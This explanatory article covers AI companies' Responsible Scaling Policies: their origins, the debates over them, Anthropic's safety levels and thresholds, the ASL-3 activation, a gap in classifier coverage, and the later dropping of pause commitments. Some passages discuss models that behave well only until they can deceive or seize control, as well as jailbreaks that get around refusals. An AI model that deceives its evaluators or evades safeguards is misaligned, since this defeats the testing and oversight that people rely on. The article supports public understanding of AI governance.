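# Responsible Scaling Policies: safety commitments tied to what AI models can do

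## The 2023 proposal and the case for conditional commitments

A Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public document in which an AI company states which model abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, and what it will do if a model acquires them. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable, by training larger models or giving existing ones better tools. The policies deal with catastrophes, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's advice. Companies use various names for these documents, but the general term is "frontier safety framework."

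The idea came from ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. ARC Evals published its proposal on 26 September 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted the first such policy the same month. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and by March 2026 twelve companies had a framework of this kind.

### What a policy contains

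In ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an RSP states what level of AI capability the developer "is prepared to handle safely" with its existing protections. It also states the conditions under which the developer should stop deploying models, or stop making them more capable, until those protections improve.

ARC Evals wanted a good policy to cover five things. Under "limits", the developer names the observations that would show, or strongly suggest, that further scaling is unsafe. Under "protections", it names the measures needed to contain a catastrophe. "Evaluation" covers the procedures for catching early signs that a model is nearing a limit. "Response" covers whether the developer is prepared to pause, and to treat the dangerous model with enough caution, if a model passes a limit and protections cannot be improved quickly. "Accountability" covers how outsiders can check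 that the developer is keeping its word, how third parties can criticise the policy, and what safeguards prevent rushed or opaque changes to it.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the edited version of the same proposal, uses biological weapons as a worked example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, but few people have that expertise. A language model that could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols would make it widely available. The developer of such a model would need two protections. First, users, including the company's own staff, must be unable to get this help from the model, whether because the model refuses or because the company monitors requests or restricts access. Second, the company must be confident that no malicious actor can steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,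 because a thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions.

These protections are needed at different times. Security against theft has to be in place before the developer builds the model, since the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. A developer whose security is inadequate must protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with the same ability until its security is good enough. The barriers against misuse have to be in place before anyone uses the model, so a developer without them must not deploy it, even internally. A developer with both protections may continue. This matters for commercial and other reasons, because models that are good at designing weapons will probably also be good at medical research.

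Some abilities require protections far beyond anything available. METR thought a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed up the arrival of models that could.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped ARC Evals develop the proposal, later called promises of this form "if-then commitments", a term he credited to another paper. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the weapons example a more exact trigger. He imagines a malicious actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model meets the threshold when its advice would give that person a substantial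 chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky also proposes a stricter consequence, that a developer unable to meet the conditions should not even store such a model.

To find out whether a model is near the wire, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that. Karnofsky described several substitutes:

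- Novices attempt comparable laboratory work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, which shows where in the process advice helps most and yields questions for automated tests.
- Testers simply ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

The usual test in 2024 was a question-and-answer exam. A model that does badly on an easy exam probably can't coach a novice through the real task, but a good score doesn't show that it can. A cautious developer therefore acts when results suggest that a model is close to having the dangerous ability, without waiting for proof.

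### The argument for committing early

The case for RSPs has four steps. People disagree about when AI will become dangerous, or whether it will. Testing can reveal the danger if it comes. Companies and governments will accept a limit more readily before it restricts what they do. So developers should write the limits down now.

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), published a month after the proposal, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 percent and thought the world could not prepare adequately in that time. He wanted a global pause, backed by regulation, on work to make general AI more capable, research into better algorithms for it, and production of the most useful hardware. But he saw no coalition for it, because some people found the risks far-fetched, others expected safety research to keep up, and others cared more about the United States staying ahead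 of rival countries. He thought all of them could support a pause that took effect only under stated conditions. Once people had agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, they could argue about which ones.

Karnofsky repeated this argument for a policy audience in the Carnegie Endowment paper. He argued that an if-then commitment can appeal both to someone who expects dangerous models next year, because it will soon force companies to build safeguards, and to someone who expects them never to arrive, because it will then require little more than testing. He added that a company that forecasts when its models will reach a threshold can work backwards to the staff and security it needs by then.

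Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, wrote in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies and governments give up potential future value much more willingly than value they already have. Because the strictest conditions in an RSP apply only to models that do not exist yet, he argued for securing agreement before those models are built.

Karnofsky, too, was an interested party. He disclosed in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In January 2025, he joined Anthropic full-time to work on its RSP.

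Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which defends the company's move away from firm commitments to pause, later restated the policies' three goals. The policies were meant to press developers to build safeguards, since a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had itself tied to safety. They were also meant to serve as a trial run for regulation and to spread shared knowledge about the risks and possible remedies. Karnofsky listed a substantial voluntary pause in AI development under "Not a core goal".

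That fits Karnofsky's 2023 essay reasonably well, since he wanted a pause that governments would enforce. It fits the original proposal less well, because ARC Evals made readiness to pause one of its five components. Paul Christiano, whom the group credited with much of the intellectual content, also gave pausing more weight. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he counted a higher probability of a pause among the ways even a preliminary policy reduces risk, though he hoped developers would never need one. Karnofsky said in 2026 that he was reporting only his own thinking, but readers in 2023 had good reason to see the pause as part of the proposal.

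### Whether testing can reveal the danger

The argument depends most heavily on evaluations, and critics questioned them immediately. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked in a comment on the ARC Evals proposal what protections would help against a model that behaves well only until it has the chance to misbehave. He expected developers to define some measure of misalignment, train models until they passed, and scale up systems that only looked safe. Another commenter wanted a warning in large red letters that evaluations can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe.

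Hubinger's answer was to separate two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, and he thought careful engineering and extra training of the tested model made this reliable. A safety evaluation tests whether the model would try. He conceded that nobody knew how to do this robustly, so he thought a policy should openly leave a gap for models that might be able to seize control from humans. Scaling would stop at that point until developers could fill the gap, which would require understanding the inner workings of such models well enough to rule out deception.

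This meets the objection in principle, but it makes the scheme depend on a science that did not exist, and it leaves out the developer's own incentives. In Habryka and Greenblatt's *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* (2023), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt maintained that decent tests for spotting dangerous models were possible. Habryka worried about the tests a company must pass to proceed, which would have to withstand "billions to trillions of dollars of economic pressure". Greenblatt agreed that those were very tricky, and in a later note he thought it unlikely that anyone would define specific tests in advance that companies could not game. He thought a procedural promise would be better, under which an outside reviewer sees the evidence and publishes a judgment of the risk.

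METR (2024) acknowledged a related weakness. Early tests are crude, and a developer may have good reason to replace one whose threshold its model has just crossed. But a company that rewrites the test at that point is under intense pressure to write one its model will pass, and the public loses the benefit of a promise made in advance. By 2026 Karnofsky had also concluded that the 2023 proposal overestimated how much the world would learn about risk from capability evaluations.

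An unclear test also weakens the argument from timing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a later LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown behaviour that looks like this, and development continued. Nobody made the commitment, so the case does not prove that companies break such promises, but it suggests that a threshold that seems alarming in advance can seem ordinary by the time a model reaches it.

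### The name

RSPs were supposed to be acceptable to people who disagree about the danger of AI. Habryka objected that the name was not neutral. He thought "responsible scaling" implies that scaling responsibly is possible and that a company should keep scaling by default, both of which are disputed. He preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which companies would state when they would stop and when they would resume, and others could criticise the conditions.

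Greenblatt thought this term was better, though it left out the safeguards, and he did not think the existing name did serious harm. Christiano conceded more. He estimated that a very good RSP, well implemented, might cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but said people could still reasonably deny that a private company imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction was acting responsibly. He concluded that the name might be wrong and that the substance mattered more. Habryka's complaint does not affect the logic of if-then commitments, but it counts against the claim that the first policies were neutral.

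### Established risk management

Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, agreed that companies should have to meet safety requirements before continuing. But he objected that ARC Evals had invented a new framework when other dangerous industries already had one. Under the general standard ISO 31000, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, systematically identifies threats, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and reduces them until the total risk is within the limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage below one event in 10,000 years.

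In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Campos found no estimate in the RSPs of how likely a catastrophe remains once the safeguards are in place. Their capability thresholds identify only sources of risk. He pointed to Anthropic's safeguards for its next level of models, which the company said would not stop a state from stealing the weights if it was willing to bear significant expense. Campos wanted a panel of risk experts and forecasters to estimate the probability and consequences of such a theft and publish the results. He also wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and he objected to the clause that lets a developer keep scaling when less careful rivals do.

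Karnofsky partly answered this criticism by arguing that regulation good enough to minimise the risk would be very hard to design, so it helps if someone makes a first attempt and learns from its faults. Campos himself reported that specialists from other industries considered the ISO standards extremely weak. The dispute comes down to whether anyone can put useful probabilities on events that have never happened. Campos replied that nuclear engineers did so in the 1970s, when they too had few accidents to learn from, and improved with practice. But they understood how a reactor works, and by his own account nobody understands large AI models comparably well. His demand that companies state an acceptable level of risk is still reasonable, because a company can say how much risk it would tolerate even where it cannot yet measure that risk.

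### Conditional and immediate pauses

The sharpest dispute over RSPs in autumn 2023 was about calls to stop AI development immediately. ARC Evals had presented RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between the people making those calls and those who thought it was too early to worry. In a long comment under Hubinger's essay, Akash Wasil objected that this made a moratorium look unrealistic, and that every such remark from a respected group made it less realistic. He feared that policymakers would take RSPs as a request to let companies keep scaling and trust them to work out the rest. He also noted that Anthropic's actual policy fell short of the ideal because it did not yet define the tests or the safeguards for its more dangerous future models.

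ARC Evals revised its text on 26 October. It replaced "middle ground" with "broad appeal", and now said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". According to a footnote in the METR version, readers had worried that the earlier text gave the impression that RSPs could replace regulation, and that it suggested conditional pauses could replace an immediate, global and reliable one.

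Hubinger's reply to the pause advocates was more combative. He argued that anyone who wants a pause, as opposed to a permanent stop, must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs, first by companies and then by law. He called the demand for a pause "nebulous and non-actionable", whereas a company or a government can simply enact an RSP. He sympathized with those who wanted a full stop, but thought they too would get furthest through RSPs, with thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

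This reply leaves out a difference between the two proposals. An immediate pause halts work until someone shows that it can safely resume, whereas an RSP lets work continue until a test shows that continuing is unsafe. If the RSP is voluntary, the company runs the test and interprets the result. Joe Collman, another commenter on Hubinger's essay, thought it dangerously naive to assume that companies would read their policies as calling for a pause when it really mattered.

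Karnofsky and Christiano both thought a durable worldwide pause would reduce risk more than RSPs could, but they doubted that campaigning for one would produce it. A pause in only some countries might push research to places with looser rules, and a pause that let hardware production continue might end in a burst of very fast progress. On whether RSPs would crowd out stricter laws, Karnofsky expected that governments with the political will to pass such laws would treat company policies as a minimum. Where that will was missing, he thought an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be a major gain. Greenblatt later wished he had added the caveat to his side of the 2023 exchange that companies "probably won't actually pause unilaterally", so voluntary policies would have to help by building consensus or motivating work on safeguards.

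## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

An if-then commitment needs a rule that connects a test result to a set of protections. Anthropic's rule used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, each level was both a class of models and the safeguards for that class. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had been hard to specify safeguards for models still several generations away.

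In Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, an AI Safety Level (ASL) came to mean only a set of safeguards, and a separate "capability threshold" determined when a model needed the next set. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), each ASL has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by customers and staff, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model weights. Reaching a threshold can trigger one or both standards.

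At ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, enforces a usage policy, and keeps security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, the deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability, and the security must protect the model's weights from non-state attackers.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had four thresholds. A model reached the first, CBRN-3, if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Reaching it triggered both ASL-3 standards. A model reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. That would trigger ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet written. The other two thresholds concerned automated AI research. Anthropic set no threshold for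 cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing that capability.

Anthropic first ran a quick check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested fully. A model qualified if it showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic then tested that model fully. If it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, upgrade the safeguards, and test again to confirm that the next level of safeguards was unnecessary.

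Version 1 had aimed to be more precise by specifying tests in advance and setting a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and a dangerous one. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, because its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. Version 2.0 replaced the fixed tests with a written case that the model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic made the change because it said predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early. As a result, outsiders no longer had a fixed line to check the company against.

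### Three companies' thresholds

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks naming the thresholds at which risks would be intolerable without further protections. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025). All three companies revise these documents, and the last two columns describe an earlier stage than the first. Anthropic's entry on automated research reflects a November 2026 determination that Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

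| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment, in exploratory form |
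| Weapons thresholds | Known weapons: significant help to people with a basic technical background. Novel weapons: the model can substitute for scarce world-class experts | "High": meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. "Critical": an expert could develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model could complete the whole process without people | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale |
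| Safeguards | Known weapons: ASL-3 or better. Novel weapons: the same protections over a wider range of uses | High: safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A documented safety case before wide release, and security that rises with the threshold |
| Thresholds the company says it has reached | Known weapons: possibly (February 2026). Novel weapons: no (August 2026). Automated research: yes, judging by expected future models | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution, from July 2025; High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, from February 2026 | None in 2025, though some models reached early-warning levels for cyberattacks and weapons |

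The companies all set their first weapons threshold roughly at the point where a model helps non-experts, but they measure that help differently. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so the company must estimate how likely an attack is and how bad it would be. This is closer to the risk accounting Campos wanted in 2023, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

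The risk areas differ as well. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and no longer lists radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also stopped listing controls for future levels, an approach it had found "overly rigid". For each threshold, it now recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It still uses the name ASL-3 for safeguards already in place.

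### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and, because of concerns about biological weapons, made it the first model under ASL-3. In Anthropic's most realistic test, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The groups had eight to ten people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

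Anthropic reported the results again in its Risk Report of February 2026. The group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent and the internet-only group scored 25 percent, a ratio of 2.53, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the mark for ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, improved scores by a factor of 1.70, and Anthropic left it under ASL-2. Every participant with Opus 4 still made at least one critical mistake. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model separately, found that it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process but made errors that would cause many real attackers to fail.

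On these numbers, Opus 4 had not reached the threshold. But the groups were small, and Anthropic gave the 63 percent a margin of 13 points either way. Accounting for that margin alone, the improvement could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0 times, a range that includes the threshold. Because Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, its own rule required it to act as if the model had crossed it. The Anthropic team that tests for dangerous abilities later called this a precautionary decision.

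Most of the new deployment safeguards dealt with jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' messages and the model's answers and block material that would help with a weapon. It vetted customers with a legitimate need for unfiltered answers, paid outside researchers to find jailbreaks, watched for jailbreaks being sold, and prepared procedures for fixing them. It also tightened security generally to protect the model's weights, and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes something as large as a model harder to steal.

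Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers the security standard had to protect against. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

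The argument has some force, but a thief could also publish the weights and so give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 report considers this unlikely. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the safeguard just as a model was about to require it. METR had warned about a similar move, in which a company rewrites a test when a model crosses its threshold. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some staff had believed ASL-3 would protect the weights even from sophisticated employees with authorised access. He thought this unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. If so, Anthropic met its standard partly by strengthening its security and partly by reducing what the standard required.

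### The grey zone

Karnofsky calls the period after such a decision the "grey zone", when a developer can show neither that the risk from a model is low nor that it is high. RSPs rest partly on the hope that crossing a threshold will be a recognisable event that a company can use to persuade governments and competitors to act. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It also could not argue that its models were harmless, because they passed most of the tests it could run quickly.

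In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had put significant effort into this question, including a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were still to come. In its announcement the same day, Anthropic said a laboratory trial it had supported had produced ambiguous results, but gave no figures. It added that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

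Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* provides more detailed public evidence from a trial the research group ran between June and August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete molecular biology tasks that represented the steps of building a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

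*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that AI made no measurable difference to how many people completed the core tasks. The completion rate was 5.2 percent in the AI group and 6.6 percent in the internet group, or roughly four people against five in groups of about 76. With so few people finishing, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group usually did better on smaller measures of progress.

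The result was still a useful check on exam scores. In a post on the trial's lessons, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anyone who used those scores to judge what a novice could do in a laboratory would have expected a much larger effect.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and cannot easily learn from text. If that were the only obstacle, better models might not help novices much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. Poor advice was therefore part of the obstacle in 2025, and the trial is weak evidence of what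 a novice could do with a model released a year later.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that developers give too much weight to the need for tacit knowledge when they judge a model safe. They pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can overcome practical obstacles, but it is weaker evidence about viruses because making an explosive requires different skills from growing a pathogen.

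Although the biology threshold was not clear-cut, Anthropic used it to distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 and to decide when to stop relying on its weaker safeguards. But the threshold did not produce a shared recognition of danger, which might have led other companies or governments to act.

Anthropic's precaution also reduced its need to resolve the question. After deciding to protect every model at least as capable as Opus 4, it reserved the expensive planning trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. The February 2026 report therefore assessed Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, partly with trial results from Opus 4. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it leaves the company with less evidence about its most capable models.

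In February 2026 Anthropic defined its next weapons threshold, which covers novel weapons, as significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In May it changed this to the ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, saying the new wording better tracked the threat it was concerned about. By August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its models might provide significant help to the relevant actors but did not meet the new definition; they might well have met the February one.

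The change partly loosened the threshold, but it also extended it to weapons about as destructive as the Covid-19 pandemic, whereas the old threshold covered only far more destructive ones. Still, anyone relying on the February wording to know when Anthropic would act would have been mistaken three months later.

### Whether thresholds got safeguards built

An unclear threshold can still be useful if the prospect of reaching it makes a company prepare. Karnofsky thinks this happened with the work on jailbreaks, which he calls a partial success. In his account, researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy pressed them to make models resistant to misuse. Classifiers cost money, sometimes block legitimate customers, and have to work on other companies' platforms, so people across Anthropic with other priorities had to cooperate. The public commitment also gave the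 staff responsible for the safeguards a reason to insist on that cooperation. Even so, Karnofsky was unsure that resistance to this narrow set of misuses deserved all the effort it received.

He reports mixed results on security. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. He thinks the expansion was good but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect the company against a wider range of attacks. The pressure did not work the same way for ASL-4, because the goals seemed too distant to plan for. He concludes that a threshold drives work best when its safeguards are ambitious but achievable.

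Karnofsky is judging his own work, but readers can check some of his account against what Anthropic published before and after the activation. In October 2024, seven months before the activation, Anthropic described four planned layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of past conversations, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. By February 2026 it was operating three of them and had given the slower monitoring lower priority because it had not found the results actionable enough. This record is consistent with a threshold causing work to happen sooner, although Anthropic might have built much of this anyway.

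Some evidence also suggests that the safeguards worked. Over the nine months to February 2026, an average of more than a hundred outside researchers a month tried to find a jailbreak that defeated the classifiers across the whole domain, and at the end of that period Anthropic knew of none that was publicly available. Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it learned of privately. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. However, the threshold that led to ASL-3 concerns novices, not scientists.

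The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. The Next Web reported that from May 2025, when ASL-3 came into force, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find a suspicious exchange without going back to the original transcripts.

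Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it was worried about. It then used a Claude model to search every message the contractors had sent. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undetected.

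A threshold can make a company build a safeguard, but someone still has to check that it covers every place where people can reach the model. Anthropic built the classifiers but failed to apply them to a large group of users for most of their first year. When it declared in February that its safeguards met the standard for known weapons, it had not considered the platforms those users were on.

Little evidence shows whether thresholds had the same effect at other companies. Anthropic reports that some adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons, but does not establish that their thresholds were the cause. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey examined six other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found no controlled trial testing whether their models help with weapons.

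A later case suggests that safety work may not always need a threshold to prompt it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a public goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, by its own assessment. No capability threshold triggered that work, and the company had not promised to stop developing models if it failed.

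## The pause commitment and why Anthropic dropped it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which no longer implied that the company would stop developing models it could not make safe enough. Critics called this a broken promise. Anthropic replied that it had always been free to revise the policy. Both sides can cite the earlier versions, which contained a promise to pause, an exception to it in case competitors were reckless, and a warning that Anthropic might change the policy.

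### The promise and its exceptions

In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic said its safety levels would require it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. It later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

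The exception goes back to ARC Evals, which worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. Its 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, let a developer keep scaling if it thought the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself.

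Anthropic's first exception was narrower. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a case where a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it.

Version 2, from October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competition. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its models, and press the US government to act.

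By late 2024, a single careless competitor could release Anthropic from its promise, but Anthropic still had to meet a high standard until that happened. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 reversed this default. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and adopts stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first, whereas the old exception only let it follow someone else.

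OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had exceptions. The one OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 lets it relax its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

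In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. This is much looser than OpenAI's clause, because it requires neither a confirmed event nor a public announcement. With version 3.0, Anthropic moved close to the position Google DeepMind had taken a year earlier.

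### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. This would probably require the security level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4, which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights.

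Anthropic's own plans for the same threshold are more modest. They include researching unconventional forms of security, keeping central records of its AI development and using AI to search them for threats, and systematically testing its models' behaviour. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4, or to stop if it fails.

Anthropic sets out these plans as public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress on them. One goal is to publish a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposed laws that become stricter as the risk grows. Anthropic can change the goals, but it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it could not meet it.

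Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its case for continuing may sometimes rest partly on marginal risk, the risk its models add to that already posed by other developers' models. If Anthropic makes this argument and also thinks the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's investors that helps oversee the company. These requirements preserve some of the candour that ARC Evals wanted from a developer invoking its exception.

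An appendix contains the remaining promises about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
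- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

In February 2026, "highly capable" meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic has since revised the definition, and in November it determined that it had reached the corresponding threshold. Whether it then had to delay depended largely on what it knew about competitors' unreleased models. Karnofsky had already conceded that a company can hardly know this. A company that wants to continue can therefore usually say, truthfully, that it lacks clear evidence of a lead. Karnofsky described the appendix as a signal of intentions, with little upside or downside.

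In April 2026 Anthropic added that the appendix does not rule out other pauses, and called the revision mostly a clarification. The July version says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the appendix does not cover, but outsiders have no way to check whether it has strongly considered a pause.

### The argument for dropping the pause

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and led the work on the new policy. His argument overlaps with Anthropic's official one and has five main premises. Critics have challenged each premise or the conclusion he draws from it.

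**Total risk depends on every developer.** Anthropic argues that one company's safeguards cannot keep risk low, because society faces the combined risk from all AI companies. Williams and Freund agree that this collective action problem is real. But that doesn't mean a company should judge itself mainly by the risk it adds. If several companies each add a little risk, each can call its own share tolerable even when the total is not. Mowshowitz expected competitors' behaviour to become an almost universal excuse for going ahead. Williams and Freund thought that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it was.

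**If one company pauses alone, less careful companies take the lead.** Anthropic says the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other.

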